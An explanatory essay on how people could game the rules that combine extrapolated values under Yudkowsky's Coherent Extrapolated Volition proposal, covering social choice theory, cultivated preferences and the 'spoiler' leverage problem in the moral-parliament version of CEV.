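# Gaming the rules that combine people's extrapolated values

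## What happens when people's extrapolated values disagree?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed what an artificial intelligence should do once it is powerful enough to shape humanity's future. Under this proposal, known as CEV, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would act where those improved wishes agree, rather than follow its builders' orders or the wishes people express today.

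Some people's extrapolated values may never agree. The AI then needs a fallback rule, such as a vote, a sum, a bargain or a lottery, to turn conflicting values into one course of action. Whatever the rule, a person or group might be able to gain more than an equal say by changing what they want, how strongly they want it, or how many of them there are.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who is choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating his volition means modeling this better-informed Fred and seeing what he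 chooses.

The example of the boxes is easy because Fred lacks only one fact. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he had less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Extrapolation corrects mistaken beliefs and poor reasoning, and it also takes into account what sort of person someone wishes to be. It models how people influence one another as they mature, too, since nobody matures in isolation.

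The 2004 paper names three ways the result can be shaky. "Spread" is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to present-day Fred.

### What "coherent" means

CEV treats everyone in the extrapolation base the same. The base is the set of beings whose volitions the AI counts, which for Yudkowsky is the living human population. He defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread out on the matter, with no strong disagreement against them. Coherence rises as more people actively agree and falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opponents reduce it less. It also rises when individuals back their wishes with "stronger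 emotions or more settled philosophy".

Under that last clause, strong preferences count for more than mild ones, and people whose philosophy is settled count for more than people who are still thinking. As a result, Yudkowsky writes, a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity could counter a weak, muddled one among 60%.

There is a decent case for giving more weight to values that people hold strongly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that Yudkowsky and others edited up to 2023, gives the example of a small minority who strongly oppose cruelty to animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so the few who care a great deal should be able to prevent it, and a simple majority vote would not guarantee that they could. However, people can deliberately strengthen their own feelings and those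 of their children.

The 2004 scheme also requires less agreement to rule out a narrow range of possible futures than to steer humanity into one. This is sensible caution for an AI that might have misread everybody, but it gives a small, determined group more leverage when it objects than when it proposes.

Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect that less disagreement would survive extrapolation than one might fear. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes, some on poor thinking, and some on impulses that people would rather not have. Mutual hatreds also tend to cancel out when the AI combines people's values, while general goodwill adds up. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that CEV treats humanity's many moral disagreements as if they all came from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses our best selves would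 reject. The alignment programme in *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

The proposal's defenders concede much of this point. According to Arbital, it seems unlikely that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions, and Yudkowsky calls a lasting split of 80% against 20% "a real possibility". Nobody can run the extrapolation, so every estimate of the remaining disagreement is a guess, and a sound design should not depend on that disagreement turning out to be small.

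### Leaving the matter alone

The 2004 paper's first answer to disagreement is restraint. If humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should keep options open and wait. If the volitions are too chaotic to read, it should set the problem aside and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. It should never manufacture agreement. The AI may find that humanity wants nothing coherent on a question, and Yudkowsky would rather the project fail visibly and safely than have the AI force an answer.

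Arbital gives a more everyday example. Suppose people's extrapolated values agree that they don't want a runaway machine to turn them into paperclips, but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the machine and leave the choice of toppings alone. If the extrapolated values seem to agree on nothing, not even the paperclips, the more likely explanation is that the programmers chose a bad extrapolation method, which they should rethink. But they should not rethink it a dozen times, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

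The helper can stay out of a disagreement about pizza because each person can eat a different one, but many disputes don't allow that. Arbital gives the example of two people who both ask for juice when the helper can bring only one kind. It advises looking for a juice both would like and, failing that, taking one that the first person likes and the second can tolerate, and to "flip a coin or something to decide who wins". This advice is already a fallback rule that uses a lottery.

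On larger questions, doing nothing is itself one of the contested answers. Yudkowsky imagines a world in which 80% of extrapolated humanity would let anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The other 20% find this monstrous. If the AI does not intervene, the torture goes ahead and the 20% lose, but if it prevents the torture, the 80% lose. Keeping options open does not help either, because the 80% want the torture to remain an option and the 20% cannot accept that.

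An anonymous commenter on the Arbital page generalizes the point. Many people have preferences about the world as a whole, not only their own lives, and these preferences are almost bound to conflict because fulfilling any of them takes resources. Shutting down the AI is not a neutral way out, because what happens without it would also suit some people better than others.

### The missing common scale

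If the AI has to weigh one side against the other, it needs some measure of how much people want things. The standard tool is the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers. Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example of someone who assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. These numbers also predict choices between gambles. A 50% chance of chocolate and a 50% chance of nothing is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, so this person would rather have a certain vanilla, worth 5. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70%, the gamble is worth 5.6, and the person would choose it over the vanilla.

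Doubling all three numbers, or adding 5 to each, changes none of these choices. The choices fix only the relative sizes of the steps between options, so the step from vanilla to chocolate is always 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla. The theorems that derive utilities from preferences have the same limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states that if a person's preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, they fix a utility function only "up to positive affine transformation", meaning that anyone may multiply it by a positive number and add a constant without changing the preferences it represents.

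This is harmless for one person but a serious problem when we add two people's utilities together. Suppose Ann has the utilities above, and Ben assigns 0 to getting nothing, 5 to chocolate and 6 to vanilla. They must share one flavour. Chocolate totals 8 + 5 = 13 and vanilla totals 5 + 6 = 11, so chocolate wins. If we instead write Ben's utilities as 0, 50 and 60, which describe the same preferences and choices, chocolate totals 58 and vanilla totals 65, so vanilla wins.

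The economist Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory (the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions), concluded that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". Amartya Sen replied that a planner judging social welfare may be justified in using richer information than rankings, including comparable measures of how well off people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes both positions. An AI that adds up utilities has to side with Sen and then pick a normalisation, a way of rescaling everyone's numbers so they can be added. It might set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. That gives chocolate about 1.83 and vanilla about 1.63, so Ann gets her chocolate. But Ann's and Ben's preferences don't favour this rescaling over any other, so somebody has to choose it.

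### Four families of rule

Suppose that, of a hundred people choosing between two answers, A and B, sixty mildly prefer A, ten strongly prefer B, and thirty do not care.

A wins a majority vote, sixty to ten. The AI needs only each person's ranking, so the scale problem doesn't arise. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that for two options, majority rule is the only method that gives a result for every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always breaks a tie in favor of an option when a voter shifts toward it. With three options, majority rule can leave the AI with no winner to act on. If a third of the group ranks x over y over z, another third y over z over x, and the rest z over x over y, then two-thirds majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French theorist who found it.

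A sum of utilities takes the strength of preferences into account. If each of the sixty gains 1 unit from A and each of the ten gains 10 units from B, then B wins by 100 to 60. Halving the scale for the ten makes A win by 60 to 50. For two options, the method amounts to a vote weighted by how much each person has at stake. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, reads Yudkowsky's line about the 60% and the 10% as a hint of this approach, which can also break Condorcet's cycles. Besides the choice of scale, Baum sees a difficulty in sacred values, which people refuse to trade for anything. An AI could therefore find infinitely strong preferences pointing in opposite directions. It could cap their strength, but it would then misdescribe the people who hold them.

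In a bargain, the parties look for an outcome that each prefers to the baseline, which is what they assume will happen if they fail to agree. Suppose the sixty care a great deal about a second question and the ten hardly care about it at all. The ten can give way on that question in return for B on the first, and everyone who cares comes out ahead. (In one version of CEV, an imagined parliament gives each party a limited amount of influence to use on the issues that matter most to it.) Each party can judge a deal against the baseline by its own utilities, so a bargain doesn't need a common scale. But the deal they reach depends heavily on the baseline. If A stands when talks fail, the ten must offer the sixty something in exchange for B. If B stands, the ten already have what they want and can ask for something in return for giving it up.

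In the simplest lottery, the AI draws one person at random and does what that person prefers, drawing again if the person does not care. A then has six chances in seven and B has one in seven. Each option's chance is proportional to the number of people who prefer it, regardless of how strongly they prefer it. Small groups keep a real chance of getting what they want, which they would not have under a majority vote. However, the AI may end up doing something most people oppose, and if the choice is how to use the whole future, the people who lose will not get another chance.

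### Who chooses the rule

Two days after writing down the 2004 weights, Yudkowsky moved the rules on coherence and influence out of the initial design. He reclassified them as "auxiliary dynamics", features that humanity might or might not want in the society that came afterwards. He was worried about inertia, not manipulation. If people must compromise on everything, they must also compromise on whether to keep compromising, and they may never get free of the programmers' first attempt. He now thought that a strong enough win might need the power to rewrite the whole scheme.

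This only moves the difficulty, because an AI needs some way of counting before it can tell whether a win is strong enough. Baum argues that the designers must decide at the outset whose values count, how the AI identifies those values, and how it combines them. They cannot leave these questions to the process, which needs the answers before it can start. Similarly, when women in the United States first gained the vote, men voted on the change.

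After the designers have settled the rule, other people can still influence its inputs. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists ways to do so and names CEV among the targets. A faction could change what its own members or other people want, through anything from honest argument to propaganda and forced assimilation. If the rule gives more weight to strongly held values, the faction could also change how strongly its members hold theirs. It could also change how many supporters or rivals are counted. Baum's examples include killing rivals and using birth policy to preserve a majority. If the AI counts the volitions of other AI systems, a faction could multiply its supporters by copying software onto new hardware.

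## How can anyone game a rule that reads values instead of ballots?

People who vote or bargain can often do better by misstating what they want. A voter whose favorite can't win votes for whichever of the two front-runners they prefer, and a buyer pretends not to care much about the house. CEV would end this because nobody fills in a ballot. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might work from a complete readout of each person's brain state, or from an approximate model of the mind. If a man said he wanted B but wanted A, the readout would show both that he wanted A and that he planned to deceive.

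If a man has really come to want B, though, the AI would count that preference. Ann and Ben, for example, were sharing an ice cream, and the rule chose chocolate over vanilla by 1.83 to 1.63 after rescaling their utilities to run from 0 to 1. Ann gave chocolate 1 and vanilla 0.625, while Ben gave chocolate about 0.83 and vanilla 1. If the rule relied on forms, Ben could get vanilla by writing 0 beside chocolate, but a mind-reading AI would ignore the form. Suppose instead that Ben spends the winter eating bad chocolate until his liking for it falls to 0.3. Chocolate now totals 1.3, so vanilla wins. Judged by his tastes before the winter, Ben has gained, because he valued vanilla at 1 and chocolate at only 0.83.

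Ben's new dislike is a cultivated preference, meaning a sincere preference that someone acquires, or instils in other people, because of its effect on the combined result. He does not have to loathe chocolate, since any figure below 0.625 would be enough.

### Why lying and changing come to the same thing

Write u for one person's utilities, v for some other set of utilities that the person might report, and w for everybody else's. The rule f turns these into an outcome, f(u, w). A rule is strategyproof if nobody can do better by reporting preferences other than their own, which means that for every u, v and w:

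u(f(u, w)) ≥ u(f(v, w))

The inequality means that a person who wants u likes the outcome of reporting u at least as much as the outcome of reporting v. It doesn't depend on how v reached the rule, because f returns the same outcome whether the person submits v as a lie or has actually come to hold v. So if lying gains nothing by the standard of u, neither does changing one's values. Conversely, if a lie would benefit someone under a version of the rule that used ballots, the matching change of values would benefit them under a version that read values directly, provided they could bring it about without giving up too much. Theorems about strategyproof voting rules therefore still matter for an AI that nobody can lie to.

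The proviso makes a rule somewhat harder to game. Anyone can write 0 on a form, but Ben may find that he likes even bad chocolate, and any taste he acquires has to survive extrapolation. A rule that fails the inequality could still be safe in practice if the only v that would benefit the person adopting it is one that no human could come to hold.

The inequality also holds many things fixed, starting with other people's values. In the earlier example of a hundred people, sixty favor A, ten favor B and thirty are indifferent. Majority vote between two options and the lottery that draws one person at random are both strategyproof. Under either rule, the ten can still help B by changing other people's values, without anyone lying or any of the ten changing their own. Under majority vote, if they win over the thirty and eleven of the sixty, B wins by 51 to 49. Under the lottery, they needn't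 convert any opponents, because winning over the thirty raises B's chance from one in seven to two in five.

The ten could also increase their own number, or somebody could change the options. Suppose Ben, with his autumn tastes, gets strawberry added to the menu. He gives it 0, but Ann gives it 20 on her original scale, against 8 for chocolate and 5 for vanilla. Strawberry is now the top of her scale, so her score for chocolate falls to 0.4 and her score for vanilla to 0.25. Vanilla then wins with 1.25, against 1.23 for chocolate and 1 for strawberry, so Ben gets vanilla because he added an option that lost.

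### Preferences as a bargaining asset

Economists encountered this problem long before anyone proposed CEV. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, trace it to Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 discussed the value of being committed to a decision rule. If other people know that someone follows a rule other than self-interest, they adjust to it, which can leave that person better off. Robert Frank later made a similar case for emotions. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned the idea into a model in which people act rationally on their preferences, while those preferences spread or die out depending on how well their holders do materially.

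A small game shows the mechanism. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, study a proposer who has only two ways to divide a sum with a responder. If the sum is ten dollars, the proposer can either split it evenly or keep nine and offer one. The responder can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. A plain responder cares only about money and takes the dollar. A vengeful responder refuses it because rejecting an insulting offer brings satisfaction worth, say, three dollars.

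Güth and Yaari assumed that players can recognize each other's preferences. A proposer then keeps nine dollars when facing a plain responder but offers five to a vengeful one, because the proposer would otherwise get nothing. The vengeful responder gets five dollars instead of one without ever having to refuse an offer, so someone who cared only about money would do well to become vengeful.

The advantage can disappear when preferences are hidden. The proposer then can't tell who is vengeful, and keeping nine dollars pays more on average unless at least four in nine responders would refuse. While vengeful responders are rarer than that, each of them is offered one dollar, refuses it and earns nothing, whereas a plain responder would have earned the dollar. Huck and Oechssler think preferences are usually hidden, partly because every responder has a reason to pretend to be vengeful. They find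 that vengefulness can still spread in small groups (fewer than ten players at these stakes), because success in their model is relative and each refusal costs the proposer nine dollars but the refuser only one.

Later work generalized this dependence on being seen. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) and other economists showed that when nobody can observe anybody's preferences, people who pursue their own payoffs are not displaced by people with other preferences. Cultivating a preference may therefore not help someone dealing with other humans, since rivals may not notice it or may think it is a bluff. An AI that reads minds removes this doubt, because the ability that lets it catch every liar also lets it confirm that a convert is sincere and count his new values.

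When others can see a player's preferences, the player would very often gain by having different ones. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's aims, some amount of the distortion leaves the player better off by the original aims. The direction matters, because a little altruism will usually hurt a player in a game where a little spite helps.

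Their reason is easiest to see in a case with two competing firms, which Rtischev (2012) works through in *Strategic commitment to pursue a goal other than profit*. Suppose the price starts 15 dollars above cost and drops by a dollar for every unit that either firm sells. Two profit-seeking firms each make 5 units and earn 25 dollars. Now suppose one firm's managers visibly overestimate the price by 30 cents. Their firm makes 5.2 units, and the rival, expecting this, cuts back to 4.9. The optimistic firm now earns 25.48 dollars. If the rival had kept making 5 units, the optimism would have cost the firm 4 cents. The firm's original output was already its best response to the rival's, so a small change in it barely reduces the firm's profit, while even a small cut by the rival raises that profit noticeably.

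The rival can do the same. If both firms choose their degree of optimism to increase their own profit, each settles on 3 dollars of optimism, makes 6 units and earns 18 dollars instead of 25. When their costs differ, the more efficient firm may still end up better off. Factions that cultivate values to compete with each other could likewise make their children more extreme than they wanted without any faction gaining a larger share.

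The theorem is a good reason to distrust a fallback rule that nobody has checked, but it doesn't prove that every fallback rule is open to this. It covers games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as how much to produce, and its method doesn't carry over to a choice from a short list, such as a vote. "Almost every" also leaves exceptions. Whoever writes a fallback rule can look for one of them on purpose, because the reaction is a formula they choose, whereas no one designs a rival's reaction in a market.

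Evolution raises another doubt. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that a population with wasteful preferences is open to newcomers who imitate its behavior when dealing with its members and cooperate efficiently among themselves, though the effort of learning and running such a complicated strategy may hold them back. This affects which preferences last over many generations, but if an AI takes one decisive reading of humanity, a preference only has to benefit its holders in that reading.

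### Would extrapolation remove it?

The natural defence is that CEV counts extrapolated values, and a planted value might not survive extrapolation. Fred's hatred of Steve did not survive it. Fred already disapproved of killing out of hatred, and the AI predicted that his wish to be free of hatred would grow over the years, even after he stopped believing the myth that had inspired it, that he might one day become a celestial being of pure energy.

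Fred's hatred of Steve was disqualified because Fred himself did not want it included, and how he came to hate Steve did not matter in itself. Yudkowsky says people's volitions should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and he would first ask whether Fred wants each desire included in his volition. The test would be the same if an enemy of Steve's had spent years teaching Fred to hate him.

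Many cultivated preferences would fail it. If a sect teaches its children to fear unbelievers because unbelievers poison wells, the fear should go away once the AI corrects that false belief. Someone who forced himself to adopt a conviction for tactical reasons may want to drop it once the tactics no longer matter.

However, extrapolation might not remove a value planted in someone like Miriam, whose parents belong to a small faith that holds the Moon sacred. They expected an AI to combine everyone's values one day, so they raised her to feel very strongly that nobody should ever build there. She has no false beliefs about the Moon. She knows it is rock and still thinks people should leave it alone. If she learned why her parents raised her this way, she might be angry enough to drop the whole idea, and extrapolation would have done its job. But she might also reply that everybody's values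 come from somewhere, that her parents' motives have no bearing on whether they were right, and that the person she wishes she were would be more devout than she is. In that case, she would certainly want her desire to leave the Moon alone included in her volition.

Nothing in the 2004 paper justifies overruling Miriam. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to start from each person's current self and to rely on that person's judgment of what wisdom is, because he does not trust programmers to define it. Miriam's certainty could even help her, because the paper's weights favor strong emotion and settled philosophy.

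Extrapolation filters out some values, so people who set out to cultivate values can choose ones that are likely to survive it. A conviction that rests on a long argument may fail at any step. Reflection is much less likely to change a simple conviction that makes no factual claims and comes with a wish to keep it.

An optimist could answer that people differ mostly because they have had different experiences and information, and that extrapolation evens these out. Yudkowsky's version also models people growing up together, so Miriam might soften among people who don't share her faith. Perhaps most people like her would. But they could also influence the others, and Yudkowsky allows that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to make sure the other 20% grew up selfish too. If the rule gives a few holdouts a lot of leverage, the optimist also needs nearly everyone to converge.

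Extrapolation creates a further incentive that the equivalence argument does not address. In the inequality, u stands for a person's extrapolated utilities, because the rule receives those. Fred now wants Steve dead, but his extrapolated self does not. Under a strategyproof rule, the extrapolated Fred would gain nothing by having different values. But if present-day Fred knew what the AI would conclude, he would have good reason to train himself to approve of hatred before the AI read his values. Anyone who suspects that reflection would eliminate something he now cares about has the same reason to strengthen his attachment to it first, however well the designers choose the rule.

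Yudkowsky did see that people might try to influence their own extrapolations. On the last page of the paper he writes that he would enjoy knowing his personal choices had played a part, though not in any understandable way that would tempt him to "manipulate my extrapolated vote to childishly chosen ends". Obscurity would be some protection against a person fine-tuning his own mind. It is weaker against a movement, whose members need to know only that more believers, or more fervent ones, are likely to help. A rule open to cultivated preferences also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's aim of giving nobody a motive to fight over the AI's initial design, because people could accept the design and fight over the preferences it takes as input.

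### Who would do it?

Ben had little to lose by giving up chocolate, but most people are attached to their values. Suppose a woman who cares about animals learns that the AI would give her more weight if she hated farmers. She would have to actually hate them, and her extra weight would then go toward that hatred, which might not help animals and could even harm them. She also couldn't count on changing back, since the person she had become would see no reason to. Changing one's values to gain weight makes sense for an individual only if the new values lead to an outcome that the old ones also favor, and few people know themselves, or the rule, well enough to be sure of that.

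The obstacle disappears when one person holds the aims and another undergoes the change. Heifetz and colleagues conclude from their theorem that in almost every strategic contest, a player gains by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from the player's. Rtischev notes that company owners can do this by picking a manager with a compulsion to outdo competitors, while still caring only about profit themselves. Miriam's parents did much the same. Their wishes for the Moon never changed, and they raised their daughter to hold them too.

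Sects and states can do this on a larger scale, and they last long enough to wait for the result. A strategyproof rule would remove their incentive to teach followers values other than their own, but not their incentive to recruit followers. Suppose the founder of a sect wants u, but has taught a thousand followers to want v because he expects the AI to respond better to it. If the followers switched from v to u one at a time, then by the inequality each switch would leave the outcome at least as good by the standard of u. So the founder would have done at least as well by teaching them u. But he may still gain a great deal from having the followers at all, if they would otherwise have wanted something else.

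Developers of digital minds would find it easiest to game such a rule. Parents have to contend with a child's friends and temperament, but a developer with enough control over a digital mind could give it both a value and a settled approval of that value, then check beforehand that the pair held up under reflection. This would help the developer only if the extrapolation base included such minds. Under the 2004 paper's proposal, the majority of extrapolated volitions would decide whether to admit anyone besides living humans, such as chimpanzees.

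Nobody has to plan any of this. If Ben had disliked chocolate all his life, the AI would read the same utilities and give him the same vanilla. Many people are already vengeful responders. Glenn Harrison and Kevin McCabe, whose figures Huck and Oechssler report, combined three experiments in which one person offered another a share of a sum of money. Responders rejected more than 52% of the offers below a quarter of the total, and 43% of proposers offered an even split. Probably few of those responders had acquired a taste for revenge in order to get better offers. In the models, such preferences spread without anyone intending it, because people who do well have more children, pass on their outlook or attract imitators.

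A rule that gives extra weight to vengeful people could therefore be called unfair even if nobody schemes. Gaming makes the unfairness worse over time, as parents and movements learn which values the rule rewards. Screening out values with a suspicious origin would, at best, deal with the schemers, but the man who was born disliking chocolate would keep his advantage. A rule that didn't reward the dislike would deal with both problems.

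## How can a wish to harm others become bargaining power?

One published version of CEV settles disagreements in an imaginary parliament, where delegates bargain on people's behalf before they vote. Under its rules, people who sincerely want others to suffer can get far more than their share, because everyone else will make concessions to prevent that suffering.

### A parliament for moral theories

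The parliament began as advice for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about his work with Toby Ord, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates trade support on different issues and then vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone who gives egoism a 90% chance and utilitarianism 10% would live mostly for himself, but he might still donate part of his income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on other issues to get it.

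Under a plain majority vote, ninety egoists out of a hundred delegates could win every time and would have no reason to trade. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if chance will settle the vote, with each option's probability equal to its share of the ballots. Unknown to them, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, which avoids unlucky draws.

Newberry and Ord (2021) worked the idea out more fully in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Of her hundred delegates, forty count only human welfare and want the pie. Thirty also count the welfare of pigs, but not clams, and want the linguine. Ten count the welfare of all animals and want the curry. The last twenty forbid pork and accept either of the other dishes.

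Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win because no delegate strongly objects to it. But the forty like the curry least, and these rules give them a 40% chance of pie. Because the other sixty badly want to avoid the pie, the forty can ask for something in exchange for giving up that chance, perhaps a say in tomorrow's dinner. Delegates in this parliament therefore already gain bargaining power when others strongly dislike their favorite option.

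### Bargaining as if one vote would decide

Suppose sixty delegates want A and forty want B, and each values their own option at 1 and the other at 0. They believe the parliament will decide by drawing one ballot at random. If they knew the majority would win, the sixty would vote for A and ignore the forty. With a random draw, if everyone votes for their favorite, A has a 60% chance, so the gamble is worth 0.6 to each of the sixty and 0.4 to each of the forty.

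Now someone proposes a compromise, C, worth 0.7 to everybody. Both sides prefer it to the gamble, so all hundred delegates vote for it and it wins. If C were worth only 0.5 to the sixty, they would reject it because they would prefer the gamble.

The gamble is therefore the baseline, the outcome delegates expect if they can't agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call it the random dictator point, where each party's favorite comes about with a probability equal to that party's weight. Newberry and Ord avoid the word "dictator" because, once delegates have made a deal, the ballot drawn from the hat may name a compromise. But a delegate deciding whether to accept a deal has to consider what would happen without one, when the draw would give one party everything it wants.

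This random-dictator baseline protects minorities, since even a single ballot might be drawn. Newberry and Ord also argue that their parliament resists fanaticism, meaning an improbable theory dominating decisions because enormous amounts are at stake if it is true. The number of delegates depends only on how probable a theory is, so exaggerating the stakes doesn't add any. This limits the power a party gets from caring about its own favorite option, but the party can still get power from how much the others dread that option.

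### Fanatics and heretics

Arbital adapted the moral parliament for CEV, replacing moral theories with extrapolated people. This was attractive because a minority who cared deeply about animals could concentrate their influence on protecting them. But *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) points out an important difference between theories and people. It would be very odd for someone to half believe a moral theory that demanded punishing the other theories they half believed, but among billions of people, some are bound to want others hurt.

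Thomas Cederborg's 2023 paper *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* uses a thought experiment to show what could follow from this. It assumes that the extrapolation works perfectly and that every delegate faithfully represents one person. The delegates vote once, on which successor AI to build. A tiny group of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible, but they would trade a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.

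Without a deal, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment. The heretics' delegates believe that the AI might draw one of those ballots, and they can prevent this only by joining the fanatics in voting for the lesser punishment. If the maximum is terrible enough, most of them will. The lesser punishment then gets nearly all the votes, and the AI carries it out without ever drawing a ballot.

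The rules put no fixed limit on how bad the lesser punishment can be. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10<sup>15</sup> minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments those minds for 10<sup>15</sup> subjective years. The heretics' delegates would still agree to this if the AI could think of something sufficiently worse.

### How much leverage does it give?

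Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people are spoilers, meaning that they sincerely want outcomes others find terrible, and that they would create a hell for everybody else. (Yudkowsky's word is "spoilants".) Suppose also that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with getting nothing. For everyone else, heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth −100. The random-dictator baseline is then worth

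0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

Getting nothing is slightly better than that. The other 99% would therefore let the spoilers use all the resources in the universe in return for not creating hell, so the spoilers could "steal the entire future". Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the baseline. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliable enough to implement CEV.

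For a general version, let s be the spoilers' share of the population and h the harm ratio, or how many times worse hell is than heaven is good. The baseline is worth (1 − s) − s × h to everyone else. They will accept nothing at all once this falls to zero or below, which happens when

s × h ≥ 1 − s

If spoilers make up 10% of the population, the ratio has to reach 9. It has to reach 99 if they make up 1%, and 999 if they make up 0.1%. A single spoiler among eight billion people would need a ratio of about eight billion.

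The problem arises with mild harms as well as astronomical torments. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggests a version with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. The sadist's share is one in five, so the threshold is 4. If a spanking is five times as bad as the cake is good, the baseline is worth 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 to the other four, so they will let the sadist eat the whole cake.

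Below the threshold, spoilers can still get a lot. Everyone else would give up as much as s × (1 + h) of the future, which is the gap between having all of it and facing the gamble. A harmless 1% can demand 1% of the future. If they want to inflict a harm nine times as bad as heaven is good, they can demand 10%, and at a ratio of 50 they can demand 51%. Above the threshold, the others would accept outcomes worse than nothing. At a ratio of 1,000, the gamble is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 to them, so they would agree to a punishment nine times as bad as heaven is good. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* makes the same point with the example of Bill, who thinks everyone else deserves to suffer and can demand more the more harm he wants to do.

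Rescaling everyone's utilities doesn't reduce the spoilers' leverage. The harm ratio compares two steps on one person's own scale, from nothing down to hell and from nothing up to heaven. Multiplying the whole scale or adding a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, just as it left Ann's choices between ice creams unchanged. The leverage doesn't depend on a common scale, so it remains even though a bargain avoids the problem of finding one.

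These figures are the most that the others would give up, and they might give up less by bargaining hard. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of John Nash's formula that weights parties by size. Under that formula, Yudkowsky's 1% would get only about 2% of the future at a ratio of 100. They would need a ratio of about 9,900 to get all of it, if they liked having everything about as much as they liked hell. That is a much higher threshold, but the torments in Cederborg's example would easily exceed it.

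### Why the wish has to be sincere

Bluffing would not work here, because each delegate acts on what the person it represents really wants. Suppose a man wants only land but announces that he will vote for hell unless he gets it. Without a deal, his delegate would still vote for land. As long as the other delegates know this, they have no reason to concede anything. So a spoiler in this parliament must actually want hell, unlike a kidnapper, who can profit from a threat he hopes never to carry out.

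A group can gain bargaining power by teaching its members to wish harm on others. Suppose Miriam's parents raised her to believe that nobody should ever build on the Moon. One person in a million shares her faith, and leaving the Moon alone would cost everybody else a thousandth of what the future is worth to them. Believers who wished nobody harm could get concessions worth only a millionth, which is too little. But if their parents had also taught them that all unbelievers deserve a torment 999 times as bad as heaven is good, the others would give up 0.000001 × 1,000, or a thousandth, to avoid it, and the believers could have the Moon.

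Bostrom's trick makes this low-risk for the parents, who never wanted anyone tormented. A real lottery would carry a one-in-a-million risk of creating hell, but the parliament never draws a ballot. The Moon stays empty if the delegates agree, and if they don't, hell loses because it gets only a millionth of the votes.

The parents' scheme could also fail because their children will use their leverage to get what they themselves want, which may be a lesser punishment for unbelievers instead of an empty Moon. The scheme works only if the children hate unbelievers enough that the unbelievers are frightened, but would still settle for the Moon. That combination would be hard to teach a child, though a developer designing digital minds might manage it.

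The rule can go wrong even when nobody is scheming. Cederborg's fanatics sincerely think heretics deserve to suffer. Under the random-dictator baseline, that hatred gives them bargaining power, whereas Yudkowsky had expected in 2004 that mutual hatreds would cancel out when the AI combined people's values.

### What the argument assumes

The arithmetic assumes that the other 99% all share one idea of heaven, so that each of them gets 1 whenever the AI draws a ballot from any of them. If they disagree, and another ordinary person's heaven is worth only 0.5 to them on average, the baseline gets worse and the spoilers need a ratio of only 49.5. Ordinary people could repair some of this by first reaching a compromise among themselves. But disagreement can also hinder the spoilers, because most of the heretics have to sign the deal and each would rather let the others concede. If there are several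 groups of fanatics, each must also worry about what the rest would do to it.

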